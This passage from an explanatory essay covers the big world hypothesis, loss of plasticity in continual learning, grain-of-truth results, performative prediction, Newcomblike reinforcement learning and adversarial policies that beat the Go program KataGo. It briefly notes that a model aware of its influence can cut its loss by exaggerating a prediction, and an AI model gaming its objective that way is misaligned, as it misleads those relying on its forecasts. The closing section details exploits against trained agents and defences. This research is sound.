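After retraining on inputs near 3, the straight-line learner predicted x² almost perfectly there and badly at 0.5. That is a serious fault if an agent needs one rule for every input, but it matters much less if the agent will meet only inputs near 3 for a while and can retrain when they change. Some researchers think all capable agents will have to keep retraining like this, because no network will ever be big enough to hold one rule that works well for every input.

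Khurram Javed and reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton set out this view in 2024 as the big world hypothesis. According to a summary by the Canadian research institute Amii (2023) of an earlier talk by Javed, the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Javed and Sutton conclude that the agent should keep adjusting its approximate solution to suit the part of the world it is in, instead of converging on a fixed one.

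In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that the agent's approximations "will be severe". This goes beyond the embeddedness argument, which shows only that an agent can't hold an exact model of its world. Whether the approximations are severe is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between tasks. According to the Chinchilla fits, limited network size raises the average loss on ordinary text by less than a tenth of a nat per token.

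### Following a drifting quantity

A learner that converges gives each new observation less influence than the last. After n coin flips, Laplace's rule moves its estimate 1/(n + 3) of the way towards the next result. A tracker always moves the same fraction α of the way, which is its step size:

$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha\,(y - v)$$

Here v is the estimate and y is the new observation. On the coin with doubling runs, a gambler who follows Laplace's rule loses the first 21 bets in the run of 64 heads. A gambler who uses a tracker with step size 0.1 loses the first 7 and wins the other 57. But on the alternating coin, the gambler with the tracker still loses every bet, because the estimate for heads is always slightly above one half just before a tail.

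Tracking helps when the near future resembles the recent past, which Koop (2008) calls temporal coherence in *Investigating Experience*. Suppose a temperature drifts around a long-run average of 0. Each minute it keeps 99 per cent of its distance from the average and receives a small random push, sized so that the temperature's long-run variance is 1. A sensor reads it every minute with independent noise, also of variance 1. The best fixed estimate is 0, with a mean squared error of 1. An average of all past readings converges to 0, so it ends up with the same error.

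A tracker with a step size of 0.1 predicts the next minute's temperature with a mean squared error of only about 0.15, but the step size has to suit the drift. At 0.01 the tracker responds too slowly and its error is 0.51, while at 0.9 it follows the noise and its error is 0.84.

The laws governing this temperature never change, so tracking can be useful even in a stationary world. Sutton, Koop and Silver showed this in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* with an agent that wanders at random around a ring of black and white places and predicts the colour it will see using a single adjustable number. A tracker does better than the best fixed prediction, which is one half, because an agent in a black stretch usually stays there for a while. They found the same advantage in a program that learned to play Go, where successive positions have a lot in common.

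An agent on the ring that could store a map and its own position wouldn't need to track the colour. Tracking makes up for what the agent's hypothesis class leaves out, but only while experience is coherent. Koop also let the agent learn its own step size, which greatly improved predictions in a coherent world but made much less difference in an incoherent one.

### An agent simulated by its own world

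The agent in the drifting-temperature example is small by assumption. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, by Alex Lewandowski and colleagues, instead derives the agent's limits from the fact that it is part of the world. The world in their theory is an infinite computer whose parts all follow the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The Game of Life can simulate any computer program, so a finite patch of cells can act as an agent, with separate cells for input, output and memory.

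An agent of this kind has finitely many internal states, so there are always behaviours it can't produce. With ten bits of memory, it has 1,024 states. If its input stays the same, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it can't produce a pattern with a longer cycle. Each extra bit of memory doubles this limit.

The proof holds for an agent of any capacity, but it doesn't show that the missing behaviours are useful. With a gigabyte of memory, the number of steps in the longest possible cycle has more than two billion digits. No practical task requires a cycle that long, so the limit may have no effect on how well an agent does its job.

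To connect capacity with learning, Lewandowski and colleagues define a quantity they call interactivity:

$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

K is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given record of the agent's inputs and outputs. In the second term, the program also receives the agent's past record. An agent that always does the same thing has almost no interactivity because its future is simple. An agent that chooses each action by flipping a coin also has almost none, because its past doesn't help predict its future. Interactivity is high when describing the future takes a long program without the past record but a short one with it.

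They prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach rises roughly in proportion to its capacity, and that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. But in the proof, the simulated agent "stops learning" when its internal state stops changing. A language model with frozen weights and a growing prompt is still learning by that standard. So is an agent that records 1,000 coin flips and then repeats them as actions in a loop, and its interactivity is about 1,000 bits over each cycle. The theorem is therefore an argument for changing an agent's memory, but not necessarily its weights.

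### The experiment with linear and nonlinear networks

Algorithmic complexity is uncomputable in general, so the experiment in *The World Is Bigger!* uses prediction error instead. The agent has no external environment. At each step it receives only its last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and produces the next one. A linear predictor learns to forecast the agent's future actions. The policy network generates the next ten actions, and the program compares how well two copies of the predictor forecast them, one frozen and one that keeps learning. Training pushes the policy towards actions that the frozen copy predicts badly and the learning copy predicts well.

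Deep linear networks, which have several layers but only add and rescale their inputs, sustained their interactivity. Their actions formed a wave that kept changing, so a linear predictor could follow it only by continuing to learn. Networks with ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. The linear networks' interactivity rose slightly with width and a lot with depth.

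These differences can't come from what the networks can express. A stack of linear layers computes only linear functions however deep it is, so the extra layers added nothing to the implicit class. Lewandowski and colleagues think the extra layers let the network change its function faster. A wide enough ReLU network can compute every linear function too, because x equals max(0, x) − max(0, −x). The ReLU networks could in principle have represented the successful policy, but training didn't produce it.

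The networks had at most four layers, but calculating gradients through ten steps of planning during training gave them an effective depth of 40. Lewandowski's team acknowledges that the resulting instability could explain some of the difference between the two kinds of network.

This is weak evidence about deployed agents. By definition, the score falls to zero when the predictor stops learning, so the experiment can't show that continued learning is valuable for anything besides the score. The linear networks that scored best can't even learn to report whether exactly one of two switches is on. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain high interactivity could also learn other behaviours that require no more interactivity, including ones that earn rewards, but they didn't test this.

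Researchers know that realistic tests are hard to build. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) criticized existing synthetic benchmarks for changing in unnatural ways and for failing to capture the situation of a small agent in a big world. In the interactivity task, the agent creates the changes itself, so nobody has to design them by hand. But the task's world consists only of the agent's own actions, which makes it an odd substitute for a world much bigger than the agent. The task would be more informative if scores on it predicted which training methods cope best with real changes.

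### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Experiments with images and simulated robots give more direct evidence that long training can go wrong. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) paired 1,000 ImageNet categories to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 more, then moved on to the next pair, keeping its inner weights. The tasks didn't get harder on average. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, or worse.

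This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, because the networks did badly on material they had just studied. It also occurred in reinforcement learning. The team trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. With a standard algorithm, the robot learned well on the first floor and then did worse and worse on later ones. Even when the friction never changed, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. An agent's behaviour changes the data it learns from, so it can keep encountering new data even in a world that stays the same.

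Another experiment shows that the problem lay in the networks' training, not in their implicit class. Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to classify pictures from five categories, then ten, and so on up to 100, always training on all the categories so far. At each stage, they also trained a fresh network of the same design on the same pictures. At first the experienced network did better, but after 40 categories it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. The fresh network had found weights that gave the higher accuracy, so such weights existed, but the experienced network failed to reach them from where its earlier training had left it.

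Many units in the networks had become dormant, meaning that they almost never responded to any input. A single ReLU unit shows how this can block learning. Suppose its output is max(0, wx + b), its inputs lie between 0 and 1, and training has left it with w = 1 and b = −2. Then wx + b is never above −1, so the output is always zero. It stays at zero after a small change to either parameter, so the gradient is also zero and gradient descent can't reactivate the unit. Setting b to 0 would make the unit respond to inputs again, and the implicit class already included that setting.

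An existing method called Shrink and Perturb pulls all the weights towards zero and adds a little noise to them. If it shrinks the unit's weights to 0.01 and −0.02, noise of just over 0.01 in b is enough to make the unit respond again, whereas the original weights would need more than 1. Dohare and colleagues propose a more selective method, continual backpropagation, which occasionally gives the least-used units new random weights. In the 100-category experiment, it replaced about one unit in the last layer for every 200 updates. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does, and the algorithm doesn't replace it until it has had time to become useful. Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-category experiment and, together with a small penalty on large weights, largely prevented it in the robot.

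Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent isn't enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. Their results are slightly more favourable to gradient descent than that, because on the ImageNet pairs a penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, kept performance improving over at least 5,000 tasks. But in the robot, the same penalty made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour. The cause of the problem is still under study, and *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites separate lines of work on dormant units and on the curvature of the loss.

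Larger networks lost less plasticity. In a series of 150 tasks with scrambled pictures of digits, networks with 100 units per layer lost the most, but even those with 10,000 lost some. The team notes that a systematic study of large language models would cost too much, so we can't tell from these experiments how soon such a model would lose plasticity. If the big world hypothesis is right, the problem is hard to avoid, because an agent that has to keep adapting can't stop training early.

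### Can frozen weights keep up?

Developers of language models mostly avoid loss of plasticity by freezing the weights before release. Dohare and colleagues say that developers with a lot of new data usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars.

Whether this is good enough depends on how quickly the world changes between versions. In the temperature example, suppose each retraining finds the exact current temperature, and the agent uses that number until the next retraining. Retraining every ten minutes gives an average squared error of about 0.11, better than the tracker's 0.15, but retraining every 50 minutes gives 0.44. Once a snapshot is about 70 minutes old, it is worse on average than the fixed estimate of 0.

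A system can also adapt between retrainings. A program that averages the last ten temperature readings has an error of about 0.17, almost as low as the tracker's, although its rule never changes. A frozen network can use recent information in a long prompt in the same way, and retrieval (looking up documents or stored notes) can supply facts newer than its training data.

When an interviewer at Sequoia Capital pointed out that assistants already remember things about users and learn in context, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." That is true, but the averaging program shows that fixed rules can still track a changing quantity. Changes that require a new rule are harder to handle. If the temperature began to follow a daily cycle, the averaging program would never learn to predict it. Similarly, the small transformers trained only on linear functions kept fitting linear rules to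 quadratic data, no matter how many examples the prompt contained.

Recent results suggest that frozen networks can adapt further than this comparison implies. The network that Zhu, Oermann and Cho described in 2026 used related datasets in its prompt to make good predictions somewhat outside its training range. METR's May 2026 estimate of a time horizon of at least 16 hours is also evidence that agents can adapt usefully with frozen weights, because an agent on a long task has to respond to errors as it finds them. But METR's tasks are self-contained, so they don't show how well the same agent would perform over months in a job where the tools, rules and customers kept changing. They also don't show how much of the agent's performance came from long prompts and retrieval rather than from what the network had learned in training.

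The interviewers also mentioned self-driving car companies that train mostly in simulation and then adjust their systems to real roads. Javed replied that engineers had to build the simulator, find where it differed from reality and fix it. In his view, the cars do keep up with the world, but partly through the work of people. He doubts that this would work for a drone that navigates by echolocation, because experts would first have to work out what training data it needs. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. Still, the example shows a real drawback of relying on developers for every update.

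Researchers could test this directly by putting two copies of an agent in the same changing job for several months, with the same documents and memory, and letting only one update its weights. They would need a training method that preserves plasticity. Otherwise, the copy that kept learning might fall behind because its units had gone dormant, even if the job required new weights.

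## Can an agent learn a world that contains itself and its equals?

Other agents may react to being predicted, unlike the temperature in the tracking example, which drifts the same way whoever predicts it. Rivals, customers, other drivers or a second copy of the same program can change tactics if they work out how an agent chooses. The agent therefore needs hypotheses in which others' behaviour depends on what they believe about the agent.

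### Two learners who predict each other

In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. A player who has the opponent's program could try to predict the opponent's next move by running it. But if that program starts by running the first player's program, each simulation starts another one, and neither player ever gets a prediction.

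A Bayesian player can avoid simulation by starting with a prior over strategies, which are rules for choosing a move given the moves so far. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) shows when this works for players who repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs, see every move, value later rounds less, and always play a best reply to their beliefs. If there are two players and each prior contains a grain of truth, which here means a positive probability for the opponent's actual strategy, both players come to predict the game accurately. They also come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

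In a game, unlike with a coin, the truth depends on the players' priors, because each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's beliefs. My prior has to include your best reply to your prior, and yours has to include my best reply to mine. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies of players who expect their opponents to use strategies from that class.

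Small classes can have this property. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each round counts for 0.6 times as much as the one before. The class contains strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, and that strategy is also in the class.

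Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding tit-for-tat to the class breaks this. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Against it, alternating between defecting and cooperating earns a discounted total of about 7.8 points, compared with 7.5 for always cooperating and 6.5 for always defecting, so a player who is almost certain of facing tit-for-tat will alternate. No strategy in the enlarged class does that, so the opponent's prior assigns probability zero to the player's actual behaviour.

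### Why large classes usually fail

The economist John Nachbar proved in 1997 that the difficulty is general. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarize his result for repeated games like matching pennies, where no move is always at least as good as the others and it pays to know the opponent's move. No class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

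- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the moves.
- For every randomizing strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever makes moves to which the randomizing one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

Matching pennies shows where the conflict comes from. If both players used deterministic strategies and had learned to predict each other, each would win almost every round, which is impossible. Random play would avoid the contradiction, but a player who maximizes expected reward has no reason to randomize unless both moves are equally good.

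Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) used this last point in *Impossibility of predicting*. In their games, each payoff includes a small random amount from a continuous range, so exact ties almost never happen. For example, if matching on heads pays 1.003 and matching on tails pays 1, the matching player is indifferent only if they believe the opponent's probability of heads is exactly 1/2.003. With any other belief, the player picks one move with certainty, and an opponent who can predict that move will exploit it. Foster and Young conclude that the players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, or come close to a Nash equilibrium.

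This argument depends on players responding to even the tiniest advantage. A player who chose a slightly better move only slightly more often would lose almost nothing and would be hard to exploit. Neural-network agents often choose this way because they sample their actions from a probability distribution. Foster and Young's result is therefore a more serious problem for the theory of perfectly rational players than for networks.

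### An oracle that can toss a coin

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large class with a grain of truth by giving every agent access to a reflective oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions programs can't. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether some program, given some input, outputs 1 with a probability above p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The program being asked about may also consult the oracle.

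A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. But if it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Agents can use the same device to choose actions. Let V be the expected reward of a move, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

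$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(V(\text{heads}) - V(\text{tails}) + 1\bigr)$$

and asks whether this exceeds one half. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.3, the probability is 0.7, so the oracle says yes and the agent shows heads. The oracle can randomize only if the two moves are equally good.

Suppose two agents playing a single round of matching pennies know each other's programs. If the oracle's answers made the matching agent show heads 60 per cent of the time, the other agent would always show tails. The matching agent should then always show tails too, which contradicts the 60 per cent. The only consistent answers have both agents choosing each side half the time. The oracle's answers are a fixed point, meaning they stay correct when every agent acts on them. Neither agent has to simulate the other.

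Leike and colleagues proved that the policies computable with a reflective oracle include every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for a wide range of priors over the class. An agent's prior can therefore contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true world positive probability, even when that world contains the agent's equals.

Wyeth and colleagues extended this to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They constructed a strategy that acts as a mixture over the class and also belongs to it. Bayesian players who use it as their belief about their opponents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in any known, computable repeated game. The result is consistent with Nachbar's because the class fails his condition about deterministic strategies. The class contains a randomizing strategy that, in round t, acts against the t-th program on a list of all programs, so no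 deterministic strategy in the class can imitate it in every round.

Their answer to Foster and Young is that the theory doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can shift the players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equal in value. This answer is valid within the theory, but real agents have nothing comparable to balance their options.

### What the solution assumes

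No program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can keep revising its answer to each question until it settles on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has settled. Their program builds a table of tentative answers. At stage k, the table has answers to the first k questions, each rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. The program runs the programs those questions are about for k steps, checks that the table is consistent, and backtracks if it finds no consistent way to extend it. At stage 10 there are about 10³⁰ possible tables, so the theorem shows that approximation is possible in principle but doesn't provide a practical method.

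All the agents also have to use the same oracle. Suppose two agents meet in a corridor and each must step left or right. One reflective oracle could have everyone step left, and another could have everyone step right. Both would be consistent, but agents using different oracles would collide. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture. The assumption might also hold for copies of one network, because they would usually make such a choice in the same way, but it might not hold for competing companies' agents.

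Even with a shared oracle, a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good behaviour if the agents don't know what game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents each show a coin every round. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always showing heads. The second could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither tries anything new, because each agent's prior assigns a very high probability to getting zero reward forever after any departure from its routine. Both priors also give the truth some weight, but the agents never collect the evidence that would increase it.

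Thompson sampling solves this problem by making agents explore. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. If every agent does this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches one, even in an unknown game. But in this theorem, "best" means the best the agent can do from its current position, so an agent can meet the standard even after exploration has done permanent damage. The theorem therefore offers little assurance where such damage is possible.

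### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea further with agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, the other agents and how they all learn. If the true universe is in the hypothesis class, the usual convergence guarantee holds, even while the other agents are still changing. To ensure that it is, the paper again uses reflective oracles, so its ideal agents are also uncomputable.

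An agent that predicts itself can use its own choice as evidence about similar agents. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose an agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its opponent will make the same choice. Cooperating then has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points for one round, and defecting has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Cooperating has the higher expected value whenever the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the agent should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the opponent's.

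This differs from Ortega's example of the prize and the frog, where the model was wrong to treat its own choice of box as evidence because that choice didn't depend on where the prize was. Two copies of a program choose alike because they run the same code, so one copy's choice is evidence about the other's. An agent has to learn which of these situations it is in. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always makes an agent expect some similarity between itself and its environment, because universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions. But the expected similarity could be very small, and a rival with different code may not resemble the agent in a way that makes one's choice evidence about the other's.

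They also call their ideal agents an "appealing theoretical model organism" for practical agents built on large pretrained networks, because these networks also predict actions and observations. The comparison has some basis, since a transformer trained on records of interacting agents can predict what an opponent will do without simulating it. The network computes its answer in a fixed number of layers, so it can't get caught in an endless regress.

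But a program that always answered "heads, 60 per cent" would avoid the regress too. A reflective oracle solves the problem because its answers stay correct after everyone acts on them. A network trained on past records only has to be right about the agents in those records. Suppose past opponents showed heads 60 per cent of the time, and the network has learned this perfectly. An agent that trusts the prediction will always show heads to match. An observant opponent will soon switch to tails, which makes the prediction wrong.

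Practical agents also use their predictions differently than ideal agents do. As Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge, developers usually treat the pretrained predictor as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which makes actions that worked in the past more likely. Ideal agents keep predicting how everyone will behave and choose their actions based on those predictions. The analogy would be more convincing if researchers showed that a network's predictions about other agents stayed accurate after all the agents had started acting on such predictions.

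### Retraining on the results of a prediction

Developers could respond to this problem by collecting new records and training again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied when such retraining converges. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that result from using it, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

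Suppose a model predicts a single number θ, and the outcome then averages 1 + cθ, where c measures how strongly the world responds. If the model minimizes squared error, each round of retraining sets the new prediction to the average outcome under the old one:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 1 + c\,\theta_{\text{old}}.$$

If c = 0.5 and the first prediction is 0, the next ones are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and they approach 2. The prediction 2 is stable because if people expect 2, the outcome averages 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If c = −1.5 and the first prediction is again 0, the next ones are 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 and about 3.44, in widening swings. The stable prediction is now 0.4, but each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from it by 1.5.

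A larger network wouldn't help when c = −1.5. The model can already represent the stable prediction, and each round of training finds the best fit to the latest data. The predictions diverge because each round fits the model to outcomes as if they were fixed, but using the new model changes them.

Changing the training method can solve the problem. If the model moves only a fifth of the way towards each new average, its predictions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4. Training on equal amounts of data from the last two rounds also works in this example. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that using data from a few earlier rounds can make retraining converge for a wider range of problems.

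Perdomo and colleagues give a condition that guarantees retraining will converge. Let ε be the most the data distribution can shift per unit change in the model's parameters, β a bound on how fast the loss's gradient can change, and γ the loss's minimum upward curvature. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the model converges if εβ/γ is below 1. With squared error in the example, β/γ is 1 and ε is |c|, so retraining converges for c = 0.5, but the guarantee doesn't cover c = −1.5.

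Neural networks don't meet this condition, because the loss generally doesn't curve upward everywhere as their weights change. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. It may still converge, but developers would have to check.

Some problems have no stable prediction. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0. This is like the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the average outcome instead changed smoothly with the prediction and stayed between 0 and 1, at least one stable prediction would exist, though retraining might not find it.

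A stable prediction also may not have the lowest loss. In another of their examples, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a forecast of 0.5 + θ for heads makes the true probability 0.6 + 0.25θ. The stable forecast is about 63 per cent, which matches the true probability it produces. But a forecast of 70 per cent has a slightly lower squared error, even though it makes the true probability only 65 per cent, because a more biased coin is easier to predict. A model that takes its own influence into account can therefore reduce its loss by exaggerating the coin's bias.

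Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and loss-minimizing models are close together if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss isn't too sensitive to the data. Otherwise they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which retraining reliably converges to the only stable model, but that model has the highest loss of any. So a model can converge under retraining without having adapted well to its own influence.

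### When rewards depend on the agent's policy

Acting agents face a similar problem when others know how they tend to behave. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. If a car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully, other drivers treat it the same way whichever it chooses, and careful driving looks better. But once people know that every car of that type is careful, they may cut in front of it more often. The car's environment is then policy-dependent, because other drivers respond to its general disposition as well as to what it does at each moment.

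The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box or take both the closed box and an open one with a smaller prize. A predictor has filled the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of any random choice. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the average rewards are

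$$\text{one box: } 10p, \qquad \text{both boxes: } 10p + 5, \qquad \text{whole policy: } 5 + 5p.$$

For any given p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But always taking one box earns an average of 10, while always taking both earns 5, the lowest average of any policy.

Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner converges and its estimates become accurate, it must converge to a ratifiable policy, one whose every action is optimal given that the environment expects that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes. When the predictor expects it to take both, the learner correctly estimates that one box would earn 0 and both would earn 5, so it ends up with the worst policy available. Its estimates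 don't include what it would earn if the predictor expected a different policy.

The result depends on what the predictor responds to. If it forecasts the action itself with 90 per cent accuracy, taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 6, so an ordinary learner can discover that taking one box is better. This may explain why Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that standard algorithms reached the choice with the highest expected utility.

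A learner may also fail to converge. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death, who knows the agent's policy, goes to the city where he expects to find the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. An epsilon-greedy learner can never settle on an even mixture, because it takes the action with the highest estimate except when it occasionally explores at random. A softmax learner can settle on one, because it chooses actions more often the higher their estimates are. In a variant where the best policy is to choose one city two thirds of the time, softmax learners reliably found that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

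But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which softmax learners almost surely never converge. In experiments with a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning, epsilon-greedy learners kept switching between moves, and each cycle lasted longer than the last. Because these learners averaged all their past results, each switch took more new evidence than the one before, as with Laplace's rule on the doubling runs.

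The experiments used simple learners with a separate estimate for each action. The theorem about ratifiable policies also applies to networks if their estimates become accurate. Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly and are common in training language-model agents, to later work. But the usual gradient estimate has the same flaw, because it credits each action with the reward that followed and omits how the rewards would change with the policy. In Newcomb's problem, raising p increases the policy's average reward at a rate of 5, which is a gain of 10 from the predictor's response minus a loss of 5 from choosing the less rewarding action more often. The usual estimate includes only the loss, so it pushes the agent towards taking both boxes.

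Bell and colleagues suggest that agents could instead learn to estimate the value of whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. An environment might also run the agent's program to determine what the agent would do in other circumstances. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues argue that an agent would have to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments.

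Newcomb's problem exaggerates the effect, since its rewards depend heavily on the policy. Bell and colleagues think that most real situations are only partly like this, and that most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond only to what the car does. A developer could measure the remaining effect by giving whole fleets different driving styles in comparable cities, letting local drivers get used to them, and comparing journey times and accidents. Switching each car's style at random from day to day would not reveal the effect.

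## What has happened when trained agents met rivals, copies and their own output?

Researchers have tested trained agents against hostile opponents, copies of themselves and data from earlier models, and some of the agents failed badly. But to attribute these failures to non-realizability, researchers have to show that the agent predicted badly and that no hypothesis in its implicit class would have predicted better.

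### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

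Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker network to beat the Go program KataGo. They froze KataGo's weights, had the attacker play against it, and trained the attacker only on data from its own turns. The attacker could run KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves, but it had no access to the weights. It started with random weights against an early, weak version of KataGo and faced stronger versions as it improved.

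The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It left stones inside KataGo's territory, which kept that territory from counting. KataGo then passed too early and let the game end. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. The team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained another attacker.

The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search, and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original program with 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, but the attacker plays Go poorly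 enough to lose to human amateurs.

People can use the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to win almost every time. Without the attack, even top players may need a head start to beat KataGo. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one with a two-stone head start, and said he couldn't be confident of doing so consistently.

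Wang and colleagues measured KataGo's mispredictions in games it lost to the ring attack. Its predicted chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Such positions hardly ever arose in self-play, so these errors had almost no effect on the average training loss.

KataGo's search also assumes that the opponent chooses moves as KataGo's own network would. That assumption is false here, but it probably isn't the main problem. The ring was in danger from any competent opponent, so KataGo's evaluation of the board was also wrong.

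### How the defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its self-play training so that 0.08 per cent of games started from positions with the ring attack under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

Training the old attacker further against the defended program raised the attacker's win rate from zero to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence. KataGo's developers added more attack positions, but another new attacker won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids that capture.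 KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves.

The second defence was to alternate between training an attacker and training a defender, for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the attackers it had trained against. The ninth attacker, trained after the defender's last round, won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. Training that attacker took about a quarter as much computation as training the defender.

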